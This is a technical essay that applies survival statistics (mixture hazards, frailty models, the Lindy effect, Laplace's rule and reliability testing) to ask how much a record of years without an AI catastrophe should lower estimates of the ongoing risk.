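In the two-world example, the average slope is zero because both hazards are constant. With two worlds, the variance is the product of their weights times the squared difference between their hazards. At the start this is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.099², or 0.00245, so the aggregate hazard is falling by about 0.245 percentage points a year. This matches a direct calculation, which gives a hazard of 4.81 percent after one year. By year 30 the weights are 4.9 and 95.1 percent, and the hazard is falling by only 0.045 points a year. The fall slows because we are less uncertain about which world we are in.

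The mixture theorem follows, at least for hazards that change smoothly. A variance is never negative, so if no world's hazard is rising, the aggregate hazard can't rise either. It stays level only if every world has the same constant hazard. When some hazards are rising, the aggregate rises only if the average rate of change across all worlds is larger than the variance.

The rule also shows why confidence weakens the effect. Someone who is sure that the hazard is 5 percent a year has a variance of zero and should expect no fall, while someone who starts from the same average but is very unsure should expect a rapid fall.

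### A whole range of hazards

Two worlds are a simplification, since the true hazard could lie anywhere in a range. Statisticians often describe this kind of uncertainty with a gamma distribution, mainly because it keeps the mathematics simple. It has a shape a and a rate b, and the probability of a hazard λ is proportional to

λ^(a−1) × exp(−bλ).

The average of this distribution is a/b and its variance is a/b². A larger shape a means less uncertainty relative to the average.

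If the hazard is λ, the chance of surviving to time t is exp(−λt). Multiplying the two expressions gives λ^(a−1) × exp(−(b + t)λ), which is another gamma distribution with the same shape and with t added to the rate. Nicholas Dorsch (2026), in a blog post called *The Lindy Effect*, describes this as the "just add the age" trick. The aggregate hazard is the average of the new distribution:

A(t) = a/(b + t).

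The chance of surviving to time t is

S(t) = (b/(b + t))^a.

The slope of the aggregate hazard is −a/(b + t)², which is minus the variance of the new distribution, in line with the general rule. The aggregate hazard falls to half its initial value after b years, whatever the shape parameter a.

The next table compares three people who all start with an average hazard of 5 percent a year but differ in how unsure they are.

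| Uncertainty | Shape a | Rate b | Hazard at year 0 | At year 20 | At year 50 | At year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.25 | 5 | 5% | 1.0% | 0.45% | 0.24% |
| Medium | 1 | 20 | 5% | 2.5% | 1.4% | 0.83% |
| Small | 4 | 80 | 5% | 4.0% | 3.1% | 2.2% |

In the middle row, the chance of surviving twenty years is 20/40, or 50 percent. With a hazard known to be 5 percent a year, it would be exp(−1), or 37 percent. The average hazard does not fall fast enough in any of the three rows to leave a chance of surviving forever, because the cumulative hazard, a × ln((b + t)/b), grows without limit, though at a slowing rate.

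The gamma formula also gives a rough size for the effect in Proschan's fleet. A frailty variance of 0.11 corresponds to a shape of about 9, which means less uncertainty than in any row of the table. For an air conditioner that has already run three times the average interval without failing, the aggregate hazard is about 25 percent lower than for one just back from repair. That difference is small enough to explain why the fall is hard to see in the data for a few aircraft.

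### Ord's result and the Lindy effect

Ord works out another case, in which the hazard is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum K. The aggregate survival function is then

S(t) = (1 − exp(−Kt))/(Kt),

and the aggregate hazard is

A(t) = 1/t − K/(exp(Kt) − 1).

Once Kt is large, the second term is tiny and the average hazard is close to 1/t. With K at 10 percent a year, the average hazard starts at 5 percent, falls to 4.2 percent by year 10 and 1.9 percent by year 50, and is almost exactly 1 percent at year 100. If K were 50 percent, it would also be 1 percent at year 100. K hardly matters by then because worlds with high hazards have lost nearly all their weight.

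Survival in this case falls roughly as 1/(Kt), so the chance of surviving halves each time the elapsed time doubles. Something that has lasted 100 years has about an even chance of lasting another 100. This is a form of the Lindy effect, which in its broad sense means only that the expected remaining lifetime grows with age. In narrower versions, the average or the median remaining lifetime equals the age so far. Ord's uniform case gives the median version, while the average remaining lifetime is infinite.

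This result depends more on the possibility of hazards very close to zero than on the uniform distribution. The gamma distribution with a shape of 1 also treats hazards near zero as about equally likely, and its aggregate hazard, 1/(b + t), approaches 1/t as well. But Ord shows that the Lindy effect eventually fades if the hazard is certain to exceed some minimum above zero. Suppose the hazard is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 10 percent a year. The aggregate hazard is then 2 percent at year 100 and 1.1 percent at year 1,000, and it hardly changes after that.

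People who disagree about AI risk may be disagreeing about this minimum. If the leftover risk that Cappelen and colleagues describe has a fixed minimum, the aggregate hazard can never fall below it, however long we survive. If that risk could be arbitrarily small, the aggregate hazard has no such minimum. We can't tell from a record of survival which is right, because a very low minimum and no minimum would look the same for a very long time.

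### Evidence of safety and causes of safety

Ord distinguishes between evidential and causal gains in robustness. The longer an atom of an unknown isotope lasts, the more likely it is to belong to a stable isotope. This gain is evidential, because the observer's information has improved but the atom itself has not changed.

In a causal gain, the thing itself becomes harder to destroy. *On ageing properties of lifetime distributions* mentions metals that grow stronger with use. Nassim Taleb, who popularised the Lindy effect, attributed it to antifragility, the ability to get stronger from shocks. Ord's argument weakens this explanation, because uncertainty about a constant hazard is enough to produce the effect.

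Ord also discusses a mechanism, which Taleb proposed later, in which a thing's robustness drifts up and down at random and the thing fails if its robustness drops too low. The survivors tend to be those whose robustness happened to rise. They are stronger than they were at the start, but their long survival is again only evidence of that strength and did not cause it.

In the two-world example, the average hazard falls from 5.05 to 0.17 percent a year only because survival is evidence of being in the easy world. If alignment is in fact hard, the hazard at year 50 is still 10 percent a year. Developers who relaxed their precautions because the average hazard had fallen would be right that they were probably in the easy world, but if they were in the hard one, surviving fifty years would not have made them any safer.

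Safety work that lowers the hazard in every world can even leave the aggregate hazard higher later on. Suppose better safety work had halved the hazard in both worlds from the start, to 5 percent a year if alignment is hard and 0.05 percent if it is easy. The chance of surviving fifty years would rise from 48 to 53 percent. Yet the aggregate hazard at year 50 would be 0.43 percent a year instead of 0.17 percent, because the hard world would be more likely to survive that long and so would count for more in the average. A low aggregate hazard among survivors is therefore a poor measure of how good their safety work has been. We should judge a safety measure by comparing the chances of survival with and without it, from the same starting point.

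### A fleet of aircraft and a set of worlds

Proschan's aircraft were real, so the weights in his fleet are shares of units that can be counted, and the pooled hazard is the rate at which those units fail. If half of a fleet of 2,000 units had a hazard of 10 percent a year and the other half 0.1 percent, about 96 would fail in the first year, nearly all of them from the high-hazard half. The weights change because some units fail and leave the group.

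Only one of the possible worlds is actual, and its hazard is either 10 percent or 0.1 percent throughout. The weights are the probabilities an observer should assign to the two worlds given the evidence. Survival rules out only the possibilities in which catastrophe would already have happened, and does not remove dangerous worlds from a real collection. The aggregate hazard of 0.17 percent at year 50 is the right rate for an observer who knows only the starting probabilities and that we have survived, but it is not the hazard in either world.

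The two cases still obey the same formula. In a fleet of N units, the number of type i that survive to time t is on average N × pᵢ × Sᵢ(t), where pᵢ is the type's starting share. To get its share of the survivors, we divide by the total number of survivors. The N cancels, which leaves

wᵢ(t) = pᵢ × Sᵢ(t) / (sum of pⱼ × Sⱼ(t) over all types j).

For possible worlds, the weights come from using Bayes' rule to update on the fact that no catastrophe has happened by time t. We multiply the starting probability of each world, pᵢ, by the probability of no catastrophe by time t in that world, Sᵢ(t), and then divide by the sum of these products over all worlds. This gives the same expression as before, except that pᵢ is a probability instead of a share. Everything that follows from the expression, including the mixture theorem and the slope rule, holds in both cases.

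The formula also applies when nothing fails. Ord points out that the economist Martin Weitzman found the same pattern in discount rates, which economists use to compare future benefits with present ones. If we are unsure which constant discount rate is right, the effective rate falls over time, because high rates give the distant future so little value that the average depends increasingly on the low ones.

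The two cases coincide if an observer picks one aircraft at random from Proschan's fleet without knowing its failure rate. That aircraft's hazard is roughly constant, but the observer's probability for each possible hazard equals the share of the fleet that has it, so the aggregate hazard falls as the aircraft keeps running.

The two cases differ in how we could check the answer. Ord calls the Lindy effect empirical when it appears in observed lifetimes, and epistemic when it appears in rational estimates of how long something will last. An experiment can confirm or refute an empirical Lindy effect. For an epistemic one, Ord suggests asking which combinations of starting beliefs, models and evidence produce it. Proschan could go back to the individual aircraft and see that their air conditioners failed at different rates, because each could be repaired and fail again. We can't do this for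 existential catastrophe, which can happen only once.

Another difference is that the starting weights for AI catastrophe come from judgment, whereas a fleet's come from a count of its units. People who judge differently will disagree for a long time. In the two-world example, someone who starts with a 90 percent probability that alignment is hard estimates an aggregate hazard of 9 percent a year at the start and 7.7 percent at year 10, when the estimate of someone who started at 50 percent has already fallen to 2.8 percent. The more pessimistic person's estimate falls fastest around year 22, when the two worlds have become equally likely, and at year 50 it is still 0.69 percent, about four times the other's.

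## Does the effect survive if the hazard is rising in every world?

The aggregate hazard can fall even if the hazard rises in every possible world, as many people expect it to when AI becomes more capable. The rising hazards push the average up, but continued survival makes the most dangerous worlds less probable, which pulls the average down. Which effect is larger depends on how fast the hazards rise, how much the worlds differ and whether some of them are nearly safe.

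### The frailty model

Demographers met this problem when they studied human death rates. In 1979, Vaupel, Manton and Stallard, in *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*, gave each person a frailty that stays fixed for life. A person with frailty z has a hazard of

z × h₀(t),

where h₀(t) is a baseline hazard that everyone shares.

The group's hazard is the baseline hazard times the average frailty of the people still alive. Vaupel and Yashin, in *The Deviant Dynamics of Death in Heterogeneous Populations*, call this the fundamental theorem of the mathematics of heterogeneity. Average frailty falls with age, so the group's hazard grows by a smaller percentage each year than any member's.

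A person with frailty z survives to time t with probability exp(−z × H₀(t)), where H₀(t) is the cumulative baseline hazard, so the earlier gamma result holds with H₀(t) in place of t. If frailty starts with a gamma distribution of shape a and rate b, the survivors' average frailty is a/(b + H₀(t)), and the aggregate hazard is

A(t) = a × h₀(t) / (b + H₀(t)).

A theoretical argument also supports using the gamma distribution. According to *Mortality implications of mortality plateaus* (Missov and Vaupel, 2015), the survivors' frailty converges to a gamma distribution from many starting distributions, as long as the probability of very small frailties roughly follows a power law.

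### Frailty and human mortality

Adult death rates rise roughly exponentially with age, but the rise tends to slow among the very old. Differences in frailty can explain this even if no individual's ageing slows down, because only the most robust people reach those ages. *Using a penalized likelihood to detect mortality deceleration* notes that the vast majority of studies find this slowdown, though some fail to detect it.

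The model implies that individuals age faster than population data suggest. In an example from Vaupel and Yashin, 1 percent of a cohort lives past 95, but a person of average frailty has a 1 percent chance of living past 84. Nearly everyone who reaches 95 started with low frailty.

Vaupel and colleagues concluded that standard life tables, which ignore frailty, underestimate how fast individuals age and overestimate current life expectancy. The life expectancy estimate is too high because today's old people lived through harsher conditions, which killed more of the frail. If health conditions stopped improving, more frail people would reach old age in later generations, and death rates at those ages would rise.

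Frailty may also explain why Black Americans, who had higher death rates than white Americans earlier in life, had lower rates after about age 75. If more of the frail Black Americans had already died, the survivors would be more robust. But Vaupel and Yashin acknowledge that misreported ages, or real differences in how people age, could produce the same pattern.

### A case in which every world grows more dangerous

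The units can again be possible worlds. Suppose the baseline hazard is 2t, with t in years, so the cumulative baseline hazard is t². Frailty has a gamma distribution with shape 1 and rate 100, so its average is 0.01. In a world with average frailty, the hazard is 2 percent a year in year 1 and 20 percent a year in year 10. A world with a tenth of that frailty has a tenth of the hazard, but it also rises linearly forever.

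The formula gives an aggregate hazard of

A(t) = 2t/(100 + t²),

and the chance of surviving to year t is 100/(100 + t²).

| Year | Hazard if frailty is 0.01 | Hazard if frailty is 0.001 | Aggregate hazard a year | Chance of surviving this long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.2% | 2.0% | 99% |
| 5 | 10% | 1% | 8.0% | 80% |
| 10 | 20% | 2% | 10.0% | 50% |
| 20 | 40% | 4% | 8.0% | 20% |
| 30 | 60% | 6% | 6.0% | 10% |
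| 50 | 100% | 10% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| 100 | 200% | 20% | 2.0% | 1.0% |

The aggregate hazard rises to 10 percent a year at year 10, then falls to 6 percent at year 30. At year 10, the worlds' hazards rise by an average of 1 percentage point a year, and the variance between them exactly cancels this rise. By year 30, most of the remaining weight is on worlds with low frailties, whose hazards rise slowly. The average rise is then only 0.2 points a year, while the variance subtracts 0.36 points.

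An observer in year 30 who knew only the starting probabilities would correctly estimate a hazard of 6 percent, down from 10 percent in year 10. Yet the hazard in the observer's own world, whichever it is, has tripled over those twenty years. The chance of surviving to year 30 was only 10 percent.

Vaupel and Yashin give a general rule for hazards that rise in a straight line. If the average world's hazard is c × t, and frailty has a mean of 1 and a variance of v, the aggregate hazard peaks after √(2/(vc)) years. Here c is 0.02 and v is 1, so the peak comes at year 10. If the hazards rose four times as steeply, the dangerous worlds would lose their weight sooner, so the peak would come at year 5. It would also be twice as high.

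### Pooled data and hazards that grow as a power of time

Gurland and Sethuraman found that this kind of reversal is common. They showed that when Weibull hazards share a shape k above 1, the hazard of their gamma mixture eventually falls, however steeply the individual hazards rise. The fall begins once t^k exceeds (k − 1) × b, where b is the rate of the gamma distribution. In the example above, k is 2 and b is 100, so the fall begins at year 10.

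A small group of units with a low constant hazard can also cause a reversal. In one of their examples, 95 percent of the units have a Weibull hazard with shape 3, and the other 5 percent have a low constant hazard. The pooled failure rate begins to fall when about a tenth of the Weibull units are left. With a shape of 1.5 and 30 percent of units in the constant-hazard group, it begins to fall while half of the Weibull units are still running.

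Gurland and Sethuraman could reverse every standard rising hazard they tried in this way, although they also constructed an unusual one that doesn't reverse. They warn that when engineers pool data from different sources to get a larger sample, the pooled rate can fall even though the rate in every source is rising. Similarly, someone might give 95 percent probability to a rising hazard from AI and 5 percent to a low, constant one. If enough time passed without a catastrophe, the low, constant hazard would come to dominate that person's estimate.

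Ord reaches a similar result with a different distribution of frailty. Suppose each world's hazard is z × t^n, and z is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum. The chance of survival eventually falls as a power of time, so the aggregate hazard approaches (n + 1)/t. Hazards that rise linearly give 2/t, as in the example above, and hazards that rise with the cube of time give 4/t. At year 100, these are 2 and 4 percent a year. So even if we know that something is becoming more fragile every year, we can still be right to expect a longer future for it the longer it has lasted.

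### Exponential growth

This result holds if the hazard grows as any power of time, but Ord shows that the Lindy effect disappears if the hazard grows exponentially. That may be why human lifespans do not show the effect.

Suppose the baseline hazard grows at a constant rate g, and frailty has a gamma distribution with a mean of 1 and a variance of v. Vaupel and Missov (2014), in *Unobserved population heterogeneity*, show that the aggregate hazard A then grows at the proportional rate

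g − v × A.

While the aggregate hazard A is small, it grows nearly as fast as the baseline. Its growth slows as A increases and stops at g/v, even though the hazard in every world keeps rising exponentially.

In the next table, the average hazard starts at 1 percent a year and the baseline grows at 10 percent a year, so the baseline doubles about every seven years.

| Variance of frailty | Plateau | Aggregate hazard at year 0 | At year 10 | At year 30 | At year 50 |
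|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1% | 2.7% | 20% | 148% |
| 0.25 | 40% | 1% | 2.6% | 14% | 32% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 2.3% | 6.9% | 9.4% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 1% | 1.6% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 1% | 0.61% | 0.51% | 0.50% |

The aggregate hazard falls only in the last row, where it starts above its plateau. Gurland and Sethuraman derive the same condition. Meeting it requires extreme uncertainty, since a variance of 20 puts about half of the probability on worlds with less than a ten-thousandth of the average hazard.

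Exponential growth makes such a difference because its doublings come at regular intervals. In the straight-line example, the chance of survival eventually falls to a quarter of its previous value each time the elapsed time doubles. Each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so the hazard per year keeps falling. Now suppose the cumulative baseline hazard is the square of AI capability instead of the square of time, and capability doubles every year. Each doubling of capability still eventually cuts the chance of survival to a quarter of its previous value, but the doublings now come once a year. The aggregate hazard therefore settles at ln 4, or about 1.39 a year, which means a 75 percent risk every year.

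Faster growth in the individual hazards can also remove the plateau. Vaupel and Yashin found that, under gamma frailty, individual hazards would have to grow double-exponentially for the aggregate hazard to keep growing exponentially, meaning that the percentage growth rate of each individual hazard would itself grow exponentially.

The plateau also depends on how likely very small frailties are. *Understanding Mortality Rate Deceleration and Heterogeneity* (Steinsaltz and Wachter, 2006) shows that the population's hazard levels off precisely when the distribution of frailty behaves like a polynomial near zero, as the gamma distribution does. The log-normal distribution, a natural choice for someone unsure of the hazard's order of magnitude, gives too little probability to frailties near zero. With log-normal frailty and an exponentially growing baseline hazard, the aggregate hazard would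 therefore keep rising, though more slowly than the baseline.

The choice of frailty distribution can greatly change the aggregate hazard. According to Vaupel and Yashin, if the variance of frailty is 1 and 5 percent of the population survives, the aggregate hazard is a twentieth of the baseline under gamma frailty but nearly a quarter of it under log-normal frailty.

### When no world is safe

The aggregate hazard still cannot fall below the hazard in the safest world. Suppose a separate danger adds 2 percent a year to the hazard in every world of the straight-line example. The aggregate hazard is then 12 percent at year 10, 8 percent at year 30 and 4 percent at year 100, and slowly approaches 2 percent after that. Under exponential growth, a constant danger of c a year raises the plateau from g/v to g/v + c.

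The hazard may rise even in the safest world. Suppose every world's frailty in the straight-line example is higher by 0.0005, so that the safest world's hazard rises by 0.1 percentage points a year. The aggregate hazard peaks at 11 percent around year 11 and falls to 8.7 percent around year 41. It then rises again, reaching 12 percent at year 100, when the safest world's hazard is 10 percent.

*Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) gives an example with two groups of equal size, both starting with a hazard of 0.01 percent a year. The hazard grows at 20 percent a year in one group and 10 percent in the other. With these numbers, the aggregate hazard rises to 6.2 percent at year 40, then drops to 1.3 percent by year 48 as the faster-growing hazard kills off its group. After that it follows the surviving group's hazard upwards, to 4 percent at year 60 and 18 percent at year 75. If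 these groups were possible worlds, an observer at year 48 could mistake the sudden drop for a lasting gain in safety.

The outcome is very different if some worlds are completely safe. In another of Vaupel and Yashin's examples, 5 percent of the population is immune, and everyone else's hazard rises by 0.2 percentage points a year. The aggregate hazard peaks at 6.4 percent around year 44 and falls to 1 percent by year 75. It would eventually approach zero even if the non-immune group's hazard grew exponentially.

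### When the worlds differ little

If the worlds are nearly alike, the aggregate hazard rises for a long time before it falls. Suppose we keep the average frailty in the straight-line example at 0.01 but reduce the variance by raising the gamma distribution's shape parameter, a. The aggregate hazard then peaks after 10 × √a years, and the chance of surviving until the peak is (1/2)^a.

With a shape of 4, the aggregate hazard peaks at 20 percent a year in year 20, and the chance of surviving that long is 6 percent. With a shape of 9, which is about what Proschan's aircraft data suggest, it peaks at 30 percent a year in year 30, and the chance of surviving until then is about 1 in 500. The aggregate hazard still falls eventually, but almost certainly too late for anyone to see it. Someone who is fairly sure how dangerous AI is, and expects the danger to grow, should therefore expect the aggregate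 hazard to rise too.

People may differ more in frailty than the aircraft did. Vaupel and Yashin cite estimates for Swedes and white Americans that suggest a frailty variance between 0.1 and 1, which corresponds to a shape between 10 and 1. Nobody has comparable data for possible worlds, so the variance has to be chosen by judgment.

### If AI capability keeps growing fast

Exponential growth is the limiting case most relevant to AI. If capability doubles at regular intervals and the hazard in each world is proportional to some power of capability, the hazard also grows exponentially. With gamma frailty and a variance of 1, the aggregate hazard then levels off at a rate that gives a 50 percent risk of catastrophe each time the baseline hazard doubles, however long the doubling takes.

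The hazard might grow even faster for a while, as in Gan's scenario. If we use Gan's monthly hazards, which total 1.39, as the baseline and add gamma frailty with a variance of 1, the aggregate hazard at the end is 1.20/(1 + 1.39), or about 0.50 a month, instead of 1.20. Uncertainty about frailty lowers the total risk from 75 to 58 percent, but the aggregate hazard still ends about a hundred times higher than it began.

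However, the hazard need not grow exponentially as AI becomes more capable. Better safety work might slow the growth to a power of time or stop it, and capability might level off. In the second table's row with a variance of 1, the aggregate hazard reaches 6.9 percent at year 30. If the hazard in every world stopped growing then, the aggregate would fall to 2.9 percent by year 50 instead of rising to 9.4 percent.

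The plateau also depends on danger growing on the same schedule in every world. Worlds may instead differ in how fast AI progresses, with each following the same hazard curve at its own speed. Statisticians call this an accelerated failure time model, and Missov and Vaupel report that such models do not produce plateaus.

In the long run, the aggregate hazard depends largely on the safest worlds. If gains in AI's power keep creating new dangers in every world, as Cappelen and colleagues fear, and those dangers keep getting larger, the hazard rises even in the safest worlds, and the aggregate hazard eventually rises too. But suppose someone gives even a 5 percent probability to a world where alignment, once solved, stays solved. That world is the equivalent of Vaupel and Yashin's immune group. If no other danger remained in it, this person's estimate of the aggregate hazard would eventually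 fall towards zero, even if the hazard grew exponentially in every other world.

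## How much should surviving so far lower an estimate of the hazard?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and no AI catastrophe has happened in the four years since. This should reassure us only to the extent that four safe years would have been unlikely if AI were dangerous.

### Four years without a catastrophe

We multiply the starting probability of each possible hazard, called its prior, by the likelihood, which is the chance of surviving this long at that hazard. For a constant hazard of λ per year, the chance of surviving t years is exp(−λt). Dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives the updated probability of that hazard, called the posterior.

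The next table does this for the earlier example, in which the hazard is 10 percent a year if alignment is hard and 0.1 percent if it is easy.

| Step | Alignment is hard | Alignment is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 50% | 50% |
| Likelihood of surviving four years | 67.0% | 99.6% |
| Prior × likelihood | 33.5% | 49.8% |
| Posterior | 40% | 60% |

Surviving four years lowers the probability of the dangerous world, where alignment is hard, only from 50 to 40 percent, and the average hazard from 5.05 to 4.1 percent a year. We had a two-in-three chance of surviving those years even if alignment is hard, so our survival is weak evidence that it is easy. This holds even if we treat survival as ordinary evidence and ignore that nobody could have observed the alternative.

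Survival is stronger evidence against very high hazards than against lower ones. If the hazard in the hard world were 100 percent a year, four safe years would cut that world's probability from 50 to 1.8 percent. If it were 1 percent a year, the probability would only fall to 49 percent. As a rough guide, t years of survival are strong evidence only against hazards well above 1/t per year, which is 25 percent a year after four years. The record so far is therefore almost no evidence against the constant hazard of 1 percent a year in the opening argument for eventual doom.

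### Why the prior matters so much

How far the estimate falls also depends on how unsure someone was to begin with. The people in the next table all start with an estimate of about 5 percent a year.

| Prior | Hazard after four safe years | Risk over the following ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Certain that the hazard is 5% | 5% a year | 39% |
| Gamma, shape 4, rate 80 | 4.8% a year | 36% |
| Gamma, shape 1, rate 20 | 4.2% a year | 29% |
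| Two worlds, 10% and 0.1% | 4.1% a year | 26% |
| Gamma, shape 0.1, rate 2 | 1.7% a year | 9% |

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, used the gamma model to ask what a test without failures can show about safety-critical software. In their version, time on test adds to the rate *b*, as before, and each failure adds 1 to the shape *a*. A gamma prior therefore works like an imaginary earlier record of *a* failures in *b* years. The prior with shape 1 and rate 20 is equivalent to one failure in twenty years, so four more years without a failure make little difference. But the same four years outweigh the prior with shape 0.1 and rate 2, which is equivalent to a tenth of a failure in two years.

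The last prior puts half of its probability on hazards below 0.03 percent a year, but also 2.4 percent on hazards above 50 percent a year. Ruling out those extreme hazards accounts for more than half of the fall from 5 to 1.7 percent. Someone who never took a hazard of 50 percent a year seriously has no reason to expect such a large fall, and should not choose this prior because doing so seems more open-minded.

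Littlewood and Strigini concluded that a thousand hours of testing without a failure can justify an even chance that a program will run for a million hours without failing only if we essentially believed this before the test. They insist that such strong prior beliefs need a scientific foundation. The same applies to anyone who infers from four safe years that the hazard of AI catastrophe is tiny, since nearly all of that conclusion must come from their prior.

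### Laplace's rule of succession

One way to avoid choosing a prior is to try to start from complete ignorance. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined drawing balls from an urn with an unknown share of black ones, putting each ball back after drawing it. He treated every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely. As Ord explains, if the first n balls are all white, the chance that the next is black is then

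1/(n + 2).

This is because, if the share of black balls is q, the likelihood of drawing n white balls is (1 − q)^n, and the average of q weighted by that likelihood is 1/(n + 2).

If we treat each year as a trial and apply Laplace's rule of succession, four years without a catastrophe imply a 17 percent chance of one in the fifth. But the rule also implies a 50 percent chance in the first year, before we have any evidence, and 92 percent if we count months instead of years. The choice of unit matters less as the record grows. After four safe years, the implied risk for the next year is 17 percent if we count years and 20 percent if we count months.

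In continuous time, the equivalent is Ord's earlier case of equally likely hazards, but without a maximum. The average hazard after t safe years is then exactly 1/t, and the chance of surviving s more years is

t/(t + s).

After four safe years, the estimated hazard is 25 percent a year, and the chance of lasting another four is even. Littlewood and Strigini derive the same formula for software, and point out that an observer with no prior beliefs would need to see a billion hours without failure to give even odds of another billion.

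These figures are a poor guide to the risk from AI because they treat enormous hazards as being as likely as small ones. If we treat only hazards between 0 and 10 percent a year as equally likely, Ord's formula gives an average of 4.7 percent after four years, down from 5 percent. After so short a time, the estimate depends far more on the maximum we choose than on the record of survival. No prior is neutral, even for someone with little information. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice in that situation, gives more weight to small hazards and leads to an estimate of 1/(2t), or 12.5 percent a year after four years.

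### What a record without failures can prove

Classical statistics can bound the hazard without a prior by ruling out values that would make the record so far unlikely. If the hazard is a constant λ per year, the chance of no failure in t years is exp(−λt), which falls to 5 percent when λt is ln 20, or about 3. So after t years without failure, the hazard is below about 3/t with 95 percent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

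By this rule, we would need about 3,000 years without a catastrophe to show that the hazard is below 1 in 1,000 a year. Four years without one show only that the hazard is below 75 percent a year.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that this kind of confidence means that if the failure rate were above the bound, a record this clean would occur at most 5 percent of the time. It is not the probability that the hazard is low. The paper discusses a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which concluded that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were as safe as human drivers, who had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. That distance is 3 divided by the human rate.

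Measuring AI use in smaller units doesn't solve the problem. A billion conversations without a catastrophe would show that the chance per conversation is below 3 in a billion. If people had another billion conversations the next year, that year's cumulative hazard could still be as high as 3, which means a 95 percent risk of catastrophe.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test aircraft software that should have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy should expect to wait more than 1.1 million years for a failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the expected wait to 114 years, but we can't run extra copies of the world to test for an AI catastrophe.

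Finding and fixing faults makes software more reliable, but it doesn't make it practical to prove that the software is reliable enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which programmers removed faults from a program one by one. On that trend, meeting the aircraft standard would require removing 23 faults, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves reliability less. They cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. If the faults that could lead to an AI catastrophe are similarly rare, years of ordinary use might not reveal them.

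### Combining a short record with partial beliefs

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, but rarely enough to justify a complete prior. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the beliefs they can defend, such as 90 percent confidence that a failure rate is below some target. It then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least reassuring conclusion.

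Zhao and colleagues applied this to self-driving cars. Suppose developers want to be 95 percent sure their cars are as safe as human drivers. If they are already 90 percent confident that the cars are a hundred times safer, they need 69 million miles without a death, compared with RAND's 275 million. If they start with 10 percent confidence, they need 476 million.

The least reassuring prior is another two-world model. It puts 90 percent of the probability on a car that just meets the target and 10 percent on one that is only slightly more dangerous than a human driver. Ruling out such a slightly dangerous car takes a long clean record, whereas a much more dangerous one would probably have caused a death during testing.

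Under this method, a few years without an AI catastrophe are weak evidence that the hazard is low. Suppose someone is 90 percent confident that the hazard is at most 0.1 percent a year and wants to be 95 percent confident that it is below 1 percent. In the worst case, this person needs 83 years without a catastrophe, because the odds that the hazard is low must rise from 9 to 19 and ln(19/9)/0.009 is 83. The first four years would raise their confidence from 90 to 90.3 percent. Someone who starts at 50 percent needs 327 years.

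Even this approach is conservative only in a relative sense, according to the 2025 paper *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. The answer can still be too optimistic if the 90 percent confidence that goes into the calculation is unjustified. Zhao and colleagues also warn that the worst-case prior for one question, such as whether the failure rate is below a bound, can give a misleadingly optimistic answer to another, such as what the expected failure rate is.

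Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, aim to support a more modest claim, that nothing will go wrong for a limited time. A developer could start with a small fleet of self-driving cars and expand it as safe experience builds up. Under Laplace's continuous rule, for example, four safe years support 90 percent confidence in about five more safe months at the same level of use.

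Fast growth uses up this margin quickly. Bishop and colleagues find that the period of justified confidence, in calendar time, grows more slowly for an expanding fleet than for one of constant size. If AI use doubles every year and the hazard per use is constant, Laplace's rule gives a risk of about 50 percent every year, however long the safe record. This matches the earlier plateau for a hazard that keeps doubling. A better-informed prior would give a lower figure, but growth would still limit what the record could show.

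### Years that count and years that don't

Adding the years survived to a gamma prior assumes the hazard was the same in each of those years. Dorsch gives the example of a car from 2005 that has never broken down. Its record shows that it has been reliable, but not that it will run for decades more, because cars wear out.

For AI, the larger problem is that the dangerous systems may not exist yet. Survival is evidence only about dangers that were present, so only years in which AI could have caused a catastrophe should count toward the estimate. If it could not have caused one in 2023, surviving that year is no evidence about whether alignment is hard.

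We can model this as a change of rate at a capability threshold. Suppose the hazard is λ₀ a year until AI reaches the threshold at time c, and λ₁ a year afterwards. The likelihood of surviving to a later time t is

exp(−λ₀c − λ₁(t − c)).

Until AI crosses the threshold, the likelihood does not depend on λ₁, the hazard after crossing. The posterior for λ₁ is therefore the same as the prior, however long we have survived, unless λ₀, the hazard before crossing, is informative about λ₁.

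In the two-world example, suppose the difficulty of alignment affects the hazard only above the threshold. If AI crossed the threshold a year ago, only the last of the four safe years is evidence about which world we are in, and the probability of the hard world falls from 50 percent to 47.5 percent instead of to 40 percent. If AI has not crossed it yet, the probability stays at 50 percent.

The estimate can also jump upwards. Someone might have separate gamma priors, each with shape 1 and rate 20, for the hazards below and above the threshold. Ten safe years with weaker systems would lower the estimated hazard from 5 to 3.3 percent a year. When AI crossed the threshold, the estimate would return to 5 percent, even if nothing had gone wrong.

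In practice, we may not know whether AI has already crossed the threshold. Suppose that, in either world, there is a 50 percent chance that AI crossed it four years ago and a 50 percent chance that it has not done so yet. Survival then lowers the probability of the hard world from 50 to 46 percent, and the probability that AI has crossed the threshold from 50 to 45 percent. Surviving so far is therefore evidence both that AI is safe and that the dangerous period has not begun, and only the first is a reason to expect less risk in the future.

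### Whether safety carries over to new systems

If developers use similar methods and safeguards for each generation of models, a series of safe generations should lower the hazard estimate somewhat. The argument that past safety is irrelevant to a new model can go too far, because people could have said the same about every earlier model when it was new.

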